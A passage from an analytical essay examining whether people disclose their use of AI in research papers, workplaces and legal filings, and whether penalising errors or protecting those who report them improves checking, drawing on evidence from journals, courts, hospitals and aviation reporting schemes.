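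Estimated AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies, and He and Bu conclude that the policies failed to restrain it. But there is no obvious reason why a rule that allows AI use with disclosure would reduce it. A better test of such a rule is whether authors disclosed their use.

Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, about 40 papers had statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed using it, which implies that about 17% of papers had such signs.

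The other 39 authors may not have broken a rule. Some journals had no policy, and He and Bu don't know when the others adopted theirs, so some authors may have submitted before the rule existed. The search covered the methods and acknowledgements sections, so it would have missed disclosures in a cover letter or submission form. Still, the policies had no obvious effect on disclosure. About two thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with policies, which is close to those journals' share of the total.

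### Journals that ask every author

In April 2024 the BMJ Group, a medical publisher, added a compulsory question about AI use to its submission form, which authors cannot overlook as they might a policy on a journal's website. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted the answers for 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals by that November. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 manuscripts (5.7%), mostly to improve the writing. They mentioned literature searches in only 49 and managing references in 8, though these are the uses most likely to produce a hallucinated citation.

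Other medical journals that ask authors about AI use get similar answers. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. The rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over that period.

AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a researcher who uses AI for emails or code may not have used it in a particular manuscript. Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* gives a fairer comparison because it examined the manuscripts themselves. They ran an AI detector on abstracts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It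 flagged 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT's release, which were presumably false alarms, and 23% of those submitted in 2024.

If BMJ authors used AI as often as the cancer researchers did that year, only about a quarter of those who used it disclosed it. But the journals cover different subjects, and the detector could not distinguish text that AI wrote from text that it translated or edited. The BMJ asked authors about any AI use, so many probably gave an incomplete answer, though some may have thought that editing didn't count. An incomplete answer is stronger evidence of concealment than a missing sentence in the acknowledgements.

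Disclosure rates are much higher in computer science. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found statements about AI use in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted for EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use. Computer scientists may also expect less disapproval, since many of their readers use the same tools.

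### What people lose by disclosing

*The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, people had less trust in someone who disclosed AI use than in someone who did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students in these experiments trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

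People who disclosed AI use lost trust whether they did so voluntarily or because a rule required it. Telling participants that a human had reviewed the AI's output did not prevent the loss. A researcher who mentions using AI can therefore lose trust even after saying that they checked every reference. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to people expecting human effort in writing and thinking, which makes work done with AI seem less legitimate to them.

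Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use than when users disclosed it themselves. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) suggests that the threat of exposure can persuade people to disclose if an organisation enforces its policy strictly, for example with AI detectors. But if exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, people would keep more trust on average by staying quiet whenever the chance of exposure was below 50%.

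Detectors could raise that chance, but at the false-alarm rate in the cancer journals, screening the BMJ's 25,114 manuscripts would wrongly flag up to about 55 of them. Detectors would also flag authors who had used AI only to correct their English. Evanko and Di Natale found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI, so strict enforcement would mainly affect people writing in a second language.

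Workers seem to expect that using AI will hurt their reputation. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. Dolan (2025) describes them in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone how they had done the task.

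The second experiment showed that they had reason to worry. Another 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, a colleague or no one, and rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two groups. The employees' age, sex and occupation made no difference.

But the penalty depended on the evaluator and the task. When participants acted as managers hiring for a task, those who didn't use AI preferred candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent AI users leaned towards candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared for a digital task that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. All of these evaluators judged strangers from a short description, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker between people who already work together.

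The penalty can be larger among professionals. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, each read one of three randomly assigned accounts of a doctor treating a patient with diabetes, then rated the doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7.

| How the doctor used AI | Average rating |
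|---|---|
| Did not use it | 5.93 |
| Made a decision, then used AI to verify it | 4.99 |
| Used it as the main tool for the decision | 3.79 |

The doctor in the middle row used AI to check a human decision. A lawyer who looks up an AI's citations is checking the AI instead, so the higher rating doesn't show that colleagues reward people for checking AI output. The clinicians also thought AI was useful for accurate assessments, which suggests that people can approve of the tool and still think less of a colleague who needs it. The participants were volunteers from one hospital system, so their views may not be typical.

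Members of the public reacted less strongly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's competence at 3.85 when the description did not mention AI and 3.58 when the doctor used it to choose treatments. Even using AI for administrative work lowered the rating, to 3.71.

Schilke and Reimann raise the possibility that these penalties will fade as AI becomes more common, and the preferences of Reif's AI-using managers support it. But *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, a study of 1,030 people who read advertisements for family doctors, found that younger participants penalized doctors more heavily for using AI than older participants did, so the penalty may not disappear just because a new generation grows up with AI.

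### Disclosures that say very little

People who must disclose AI use can still reveal as little as possible. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), researchers described disclosure as an honour system because nobody verifies the statements. Several preferred to be vague, and one said they would "keep it high level" because of how readers might react. That concern may be justified, since *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on news articles, found that detailed disclosures lowered readers' trust, while one-line disclosures did not.

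The high disclosure rate at ICLR is less impressive because some of the disclosures were copied. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 submissions with no authors in common. The statement, which an AI detector classified as AI-generated, says that the authors take full responsibility for the content, but copying it is no evidence that they checked their papers.

In a survey of 109 computer scientists, 71% wanted authors to accept responsibility in their AI disclosures, but only 23% of disclosures at ICLR and 2% at EMNLP included this. Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned using AI to edit text, which the scientists thought authors rarely needed to disclose. Few mentioned more consequential uses, such as generating artificial data (2.1%), although authors may have used AI less often for those.

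### Hidden use at work

Employees outside research also hide AI use. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 57% of employees who used AI at work had hidden it or presented AI-generated content as their own, and 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Both figures include people who had done so only rarely. The 66%, for example, is made up of 24% who answered "rarely" and 42% who answered "sometimes" or more often.

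The two totals don't show whether the employees who hide their AI use are also the ones who don't check its output. The overlap could be as small as 23% of employees, in which case only 40% of those who hid their use would ever have relied on unevaluated output. It could also be large enough to include everyone who hid their use. If hiding and not checking were unrelated, 66% of those who hid their use and 66% of those who did not would have relied on unevaluated output.

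Rule-breaking was most common where employers banned generative AI. In those workplaces, 67% of AI users reported conduct such as putting company information into public tools, compared with 56% where a policy guided AI use and 33% where there was no policy. The report suggests that bans may be ineffective. However, only employees who used AI were asked these questions. A ban that stopped nine in ten employees from using AI could still show a high rate of rule-breaking, because only the remaining employees, who were already willing to break the rule, would have been asked.

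The software company Atlassian reports a much lower rate of hiding. Nearly 80% of the knowledge workers it surveyed said they are entirely open with managers and colleagues about using AI. The survey may have reached people in more AI-friendly workplaces. People will also give a more flattering answer when asked whether they are generally open than when asked whether they have ever avoided revealing AI use.

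### Do penalties for errors cause the hiding?

Most of this evidence concerns people who had made no error. The employees in Reif's experiments had done nothing wrong, and the people who imagined using AI were reluctant to mention it though they faced no fine. Medical journals receive few disclosures even from authors who face no accusation. Penalties for errors therefore can't be the only reason people hide AI use, and the loss of trust may well matter more.

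The timing doesn't suggest that penalties made hiding worse overall, either. The disclosure rate in He and Bu's study was lowest in early 2023, before the Avianca fine, and declared AI use at the JAMA Network journals more than doubled while courts were sanctioning more and more lawyers. This is weak evidence, because AI use was also growing and few medical researchers worry about court fines. Disclosure might have risen faster without the penalties.

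Penalties for errors could still make authors more likely to hide AI use, as deterrence theory suggests, if they expect disclosure to make editors check their references more closely. The threat of retraction for undisclosed AI use may also discourage authors from admitting it after publication.

A ban on AI use gives people a more direct reason to hide it than a penalty for errors does, because someone who checks the output has still broken the ban. In late 2023 the cancer journals prohibited reviewers from using generative AI. The number of reviews with AI-generated text fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year, then began to rise again. In 2024 the detector found such text in 348 of 7,211 reviews (4.8%). Those reviewers could not have disclosed their AI use without admitting they had broken the rule. Perlis and colleagues suggest that a similar prohibition may explain why so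 few reviewers at the JAMA Network journals declared AI use.

People who don't disclose their AI use may still check its output carefully. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate from 1 to 5 how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks. Ratings were 0.44 points lower when the author did most of the work and closely verified the AI's output than when the question didn't mention the author's involvement. They were 0.49 points higher than that baseline when the author supervised the AI only loosely. Researchers who share this view and check thoroughly will feel less obliged to disclose. The survey measured opinions, not what the scientists did with their own papers, but it is a reason not to assume that undisclosed AI use is unchecked.

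ICLR's 2026 submissions could provide a direct test. Mohapatra and Pruthi have already identified which papers contained a disclosure, and the conference ran software to find fake references. Among papers with signs of AI-written text, researchers could compare the rate of fake references in those that disclosed AI use and those that did not. If the rates were similar, editors could infer little about checking from disclosure. The comparison should leave out papers with copied statements, or at least count them separately.

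### Disclosure orders and certification of checking

Courts have tried disclosure orders, such as the one in the Northern District of Texas, which cover the use of AI. They have also tried certification rules, such as Florida's 2026 amendment, which cover citations regardless of how the lawyer found them.

Two other states are considering certification or something close to it. According to Demir, the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

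A lawyer who doesn't check citations that turn out to be correct violates a duty to verify, but not a rule that only requires a true statement that the citations are right. The table assumes that checking finds every error.

| What the lawyer does | Order to disclose AI use | Florida's rule | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI, says so and checks | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| Uses AI, hides it and checks | Breaks | Obeys | Obeys |
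| Uses AI, says so and does not check | Obeys | Obeys only if the citations happen to be right | Breaks |
| Uses no AI and does not check | Obeys | Obeys only if the citations happen to be right | Breaks |

A disclosure order rewards lawyers for being candid about using AI but does nothing to discourage them from filing a draft they have not read. Florida's rule rewards accuracy, and California's proposal rewards the act of checking, although a court would seldom learn that a lawyer had failed to check unless a citation turned out to be false.

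Certification also avoids most of the loss of trust seen in the experiments. Under a disclosure order, only lawyers who used AI have to make a statement that may lower a judge's opinion of them. Under Florida's rule, every lawyer makes the same statement, so it doesn't reveal who used AI or give anyone a reason to hide AI use before filing. A lawyer caught with an invented case may still lie about where it came from.

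Disclosure does help a court choose which briefs to check. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs, 400 of them written with AI, and 40 of those 400 contain a false citation. Lawyers disclose AI use in 100 of the 400, and the court's clerk has time to check 100 briefs. Checking the disclosed briefs would uncover about 10 with false citations, while checking 100 at random would uncover about 4. But if the clerk checked only disclosed briefs, lawyers who didn't disclose would face no check. Once lawyers noticed this, fewer would disclose the next year, and disclosure would become less useful to the court. A court could avoid this by having the clerk also check some briefs without a disclosure.

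Nobody seems to have tested whether certification makes lawyers check more, and Florida's rule is still new. In laboratory experiments, neither a "Verify" prompt nor a reminder of legal responsibility clearly increased checking. A statement that appears in every filing could become as automatic as the one in the 95 ICLR papers. Certification might matter more after an error. If the federal courts adopted the similar wording that Barksdale proposed, a lawyer who had signed it without opening any of the cases would find it harder to claim mere carelessness, even where a judge has to find bad faith.

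The wording also affects what lawyers will check. "Accurately cited" in Florida's rule might cover only a case's name, volume and page, which would encourage lawyers to look up case names and go no further. The Texas proposal mentions quotations and holdings, but a lawyer who overstates a real holding hasn't necessarily fabricated it. California's duty to verify leaves open what verifying means, the same argument Rajan made in Philadelphia after he had one chatbot check another's citations. A rule could settle both what to check and how by requiring the signer, or someone the signer names, to have read the cited passage in a legal database or an official report.

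## Evidence from medicine and aviation on punishing errors

People in medicine and aviation have argued for decades about whether punishing mistakes prevents them or just stops people from reporting them. Both fields have changed their rules more than once, and in some cases people counted the reports that followed.

### Hospital units that reported more errors

In 1996 Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, published research on drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. She expected the units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors. According to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her paper, medical investigators spent six months looking for errors by reviewing patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found rates ranging from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per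 thousand patient days.

Investigators found errors at a higher rate in units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74).

Edmondson concluded that staff in these units were more willing to report errors, not that they made more of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors found only through voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also showed up in the charts. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit. A nurse who had made a mistake in one of the punitive units said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad," according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

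A reported error rate can therefore rise while care gets safer. Suppose a ward makes 20 drug errors a month and its staff report a quarter of them, or five. A new manager stops blaming people for mistakes, and the staff start reporting 80%. If they also learn enough from the reports to halve their errors to ten, the manager will receive eight reports a month instead of five.

Edmondson could not show that the open units were safer, because she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they detected. Her sample of eight units was also very small.

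### Malpractice lawsuits and the quality of care

The threat of a lawsuit is medicine's nearest equivalent to a court fine. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals give better care when they face a greater risk of malpractice claims.

| Outcome | Studies | Found no association | Found some association |
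|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Most of the studies that did find an association found only limited evidence for it.

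The review may understate the benefit of liability. In an accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, Sage and Underhill (2020) point out that 21 of the 37 studies measured liability risk by the number or cost of claims, or by the cost of insurance. Bad care leads to more claims, so a hospital with many lawsuits may have worse doctors to begin with. If lawsuits then made those doctors somewhat more careful, the two effects could cancel out and the study would find no effect.

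They also doubt that doctors receive a clear enough signal to respond to. Many negligently injured patients never sue, and some patients sue without good grounds. Doctors often don't know their state's law and rely on rumours and anecdotes about lawsuits.

Fines for invented citations send a clearer signal than malpractice liability does, because a court will hardly ever fine a lawyer for inventing a case that actually exists. Insurance also reduces what a doctor pays after a malpractice award, whereas a judge can make a lawyer pay a fine personally. These fines could therefore work better than malpractice liability has, but the review is still a reason not to assume that a penalty improves work just because people fear it.

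The clinical standard the law sets for doctors may affect the quality of care more than the damages it makes them pay. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* used decades of American hospital records and changes in state law, such as caps on damages, to estimate that liability plays at most a modest role in improving care. However, another version of the study found some evidence that treatment improved when states started holding doctors to a higher clinical standard. If lawyers respond similarly, a ruling that they must read the cases they cite could improve checking more than a larger fine for citing fake ones.

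### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can fine or suspend them, set up a scheme for reporting mistakes. It soon handed the reports over to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules of the scheme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

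A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA a report of what happened. NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the pilot, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then removes any other identifying details from the report. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them against anyone.

If the FAA hears of the mistake from someone else, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot can show that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The FAA treats the report as a sign of "a constructive attitude". The waiver does not cover:

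- deliberate violations
- crimes and accidents, which NASA reports to the authorities with the names attached
- conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence
- anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

This resembles the discount for self-reporting that economists recommend, except that the FAA normally learns who reported only if a pilot claims the waiver. Pilots and others in aviation do use it. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes annual reports growing from about 3,000 to 32,000, and *CALLBACK*, the newsletter of NASA's programme, now gives a figure of more than 10,000 a month.

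There is much less evidence that the reports changed how people fly. NASA sends alerts about hazards to organisations that can fix them, but the number of alerts does not show whether anyone acted on them. Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) notes that following up on changes in the industry is difficult, expensive and largely outside the programme's scope. Accident rates can't show whether the reports had an effect either, because serious accidents are rare and aviation has adopted many other safety measures since 1975.

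A bar association could run a similar scheme for lawyers, but it would also have to require them to withdraw any false citation they report. A pilot's mistake is usually over by the time the pilot reports it, whereas a false citation stays in the brief and may mislead the judge. Withdrawing the citation would tell the court and the opponent who had made the mistake.

### Denmark's two reporting laws

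Denmark protected people who report errors first in aviation and, three years later, in hospitals. Before 2001, air traffic controllers often kept quiet when two aircraft came too close together, because they feared punishment. A new law made reporting compulsory and gave immunity to anyone who reported within 72 hours. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), the immunity does not cover accidents, gross negligence or substance abuse, and revealing a reporter's identity is an offence.

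In the first year, the number of reports from controllers rose from 15 to 980, which Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) cites as evidence that the law worked. But the same document reports that all 15 earlier reports concerned aircraft that came too close together, and that controllers filed 40 to 50 such reports under the new law. Reports of this kind therefore roughly tripled, and most of the other 930 or so were about things that controllers had not previously reported. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003), which the Danish authorities wrote for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

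Even these smaller increases can't be attributed to immunity alone, because the same law made it illegal not to report. A country that introduced only one of the two measures would be a better test.

Denmark's hospital law took effect in January 2004. It requires staff to report harmful events and near misses, and it bars employers and regulators from disciplining anyone as a result of a report. A patient's complaint can still lead to discipline. In *The Danish patient safety experience* (2005), Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues write that hospitals submitted 5,740 reports in the first year, when the health authorities had expected about 3,000. The paper gives no national figure from before the law, so it doesn't show how much reporting increased.

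Later counts are hard to interpret. The Copenhagen Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017) says that hospital reports fell from 51,039 in 2013 to 42,797 in 2016. A representative of a patient safety organisation said the organisation could not tell whether the fall was chance or a real drop in incidents. The Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Improving diagnosis in Danish healthcare* (2023) puts the total by 2023 at more than 200,000 a year, but that figure includes reports from patients.

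Estimates of how much staff leave out vary widely. The Health Foundation describes an evaluation of the first two years in which doctors reported 85% of the harmful events they were involved in and nurses 89%. *Learning and feedback Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* cites a study that put the share at 4%. The high figures probably reflect what staff said about their own reporting. If the 4% figure is right, a rise to 5% would increase the number of reports by a quarter without any change in safety.

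The evaluation also found that fear of sanctions kept very few staff from reporting. The law may have removed that fear, or fear may never have been the main obstacle. People also don't report because they are busy or find the forms difficult. Staff have less reason to report if nobody reads their reports, and Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national audit office, found that the agency in charge reviewed only a limited number of them.

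Some reports did lead to changes. After 12 reports of operations on the wrong patient or body part, five of which were caught before the first cut, Copenhagen's hospitals adopted a checking procedure for all surgical departments. But it is unknown whether reporting systems make patients safer overall. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *National and regional incident reporting systems for unwanted events in patient care* searched 3,458 references for studies of their effect on deaths, readmissions and other serious events, and found none that met its criteria. The evidence that protecting people from punishment improves care is therefore no stronger than the evidence that suing them does.

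### Confessions that end the inquiry

Fear of punishment can lead people to report errors but withhold the details. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* followed an unnamed organisation with 400 front-line operators for two years. At first, operators had to report incidents to their line managers, who usually responded with a reprimand or extra training. Operators readily confessed because they knew that someone else would probably report them if they didn't, but they said as little as possible. A brief confession of carelessness let everyone close the case. One operator admitted, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and added that the manager had encouraged this.

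About six months into the study, the organisation let staff report confidentially to a safety team made up of fellow operators. Staff then sent in more reports, with fuller accounts of the causes. In interviews, operators said the main reason was the feeling that they could make a difference, not the lack of punishment. The study covers a single organisation, which made reports confidential and changed who received them at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

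Sanctioned lawyers may be doing something similar. A lawyer who apologises, blames a paralegal and promises to take a course gives the judge a reason to close the matter. The judge may never learn which tool produced the fake case, who had time to check it, or whether the same thing happened in other briefs. This conceals less than lying about using AI does, but lighter sanctions for prompt admissions could encourage it unless the judge also asks for a full account.

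### Just culture and the line at recklessness

In the 1990s some organisations tried to stop blaming people for errors altogether. In a foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, the psychologist James Reason objects that this ignored people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things. He prefers a just culture, in which people can report honest slips without fear but know which conduct will still bring punishment. He writes that in aviation organisations that have tried to draw this line, only about 10% of the actions behind bad events count as culpable.

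People disagree about where to draw the line. New Zealand's aviation authority draws it at recklessness, which roughly means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. It deliberately leaves out ordinary negligence because it believes more people will then report their mistakes. Critics can fairly reply that this protects careless people, who also cause harm. A careless person could even avoid punishment by reporting every mistake while changing nothing.

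Some schemes guard against this. The FAA denies the waiver to anyone it has found in violation in the past five years, and Alaska Airlines keeps the right to discipline employees whose repeated errors show a general lack of care.

The objection is weaker for hallucinated citations than it might seem. A lawyer who didn't know in early 2023 that chatbots invent cases was careless at worst when drafting the brief. A lawyer who knows it now and files a chatbot's citations without opening any of them knowingly takes a risk. A just culture would punish that lawyer but protect one who looked up every case and misread a page. However, it is hard to prove what a lawyer knew, which gives lawyers a reason to claim ignorance. Federal courts that require bad faith for sanctions already face this problem.

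### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

Doctors who use AI can be sued for ignoring it when it was right or for following it when it was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or a chest abnormality. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about AI.

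*AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, from AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that 50.0% of jurors held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the brain bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed, 72.9% did. In the lung cancer case, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

Jurors could have had a better reason for their verdicts than rewarding agreement with the AI. If the AI found the bleed, a competent radiologist could probably have found it too, and if the AI missed it, the bleed may have been hard to see. Consistent with this explanation, the share of jurors who held the radiologist liable for overriding the AI fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they learned that half of its alarms were false. Agreeing with the AI was not a safe defence, since at least half of the jurors still blamed a radiologist who had made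 the same mistake as the AI.

Reasonable verdicts can still create a bad incentive, because these jurors saw only cases in which the AI's alarm was correct. Suppose an AI flags bleeds in 100 scans that a radiologist thinks are clear, and it is right about ten of them. The table shows what happens if every patient with a missed bleed sues and juries react as they did in the experiment.

| What the radiologist does | Missed bleeds | False diagnoses | Lawsuits lost over missed bleeds |
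|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides every alarm | 10 | 0 | About 7 |
| Looks again and finds eight of the bleeds | 2 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| Accepts every alarm | 0 | 90 | None |

Looking again is far better than ignoring the AI, but a radiologist who cares only about these lawsuits will accept every alarm. A false diagnosis can also do harm, for example by denying a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug. If patients harmed by false diagnoses also sued, radiologists would have less reason to accept every alarm, but the experiment did not test such cases.

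A second experiment gives more hope that liability can reward checking. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The diagnosis was equally wrong in both versions, so the jurors were giving credit for the second reading.

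Real jurors would have to learn about that effort from the hospital's records. Liability may encourage doctors to record a second reading, whether or not they look closely the second time. In the space-capsule experiments, people opened every reading they needed and still missed what it showed. A hospital might also prefer not to keep a record of the AI's alarms, since a correct alarm that a doctor overruled is strong evidence for the patient. Doctors who expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI have another reason to leave that out of their notes.

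These predictions about doctors come from experiments on jurors. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* mentions other research in which AI led doctors to change their minds about treatment, but they could have done so because the advice was persuasive, without thinking about a lawsuit.

### Why false citations are different

Hospitals and aviation authorities offer protection to people who report their own mistakes because those people may be the only ones who know what happened. If a nurse gives the wrong dose and the patient recovers, others may never find out. Danish law requires doctors and nurses to report such incidents, but The Copenhagen Post describes research suggesting that they often don't.

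Anyone with access to a legal database can look up an invented case, so a court doesn't need to offer immunity to find it. Punishment is also less likely to reduce the number of errors that come to light, because lawyers can't stop their opponents from checking. The same is true of invented references in published papers. The strongest argument for protecting pilots and nurses from punishment is much weaker for these errors.

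It is stronger for misstated holdings, which an opponent may not take the time to find, and for the cause of an error. Only the lawyer and perhaps a few colleagues know which AI tool they used, what they checked and why they missed the mistake.

The case for protecting people who report errors is strongest when a law firm catches the error before filing. A junior lawyer who finds an invented case in a draft may keep quiet to avoid admitting that they used AI, and no court record will ever show the error. If the firm promised not to discipline anyone for such reports, it could learn which tools invent cases and which deadlines lead people to skip checks. It would give up little by making that promise, since the false citation never reached a court.
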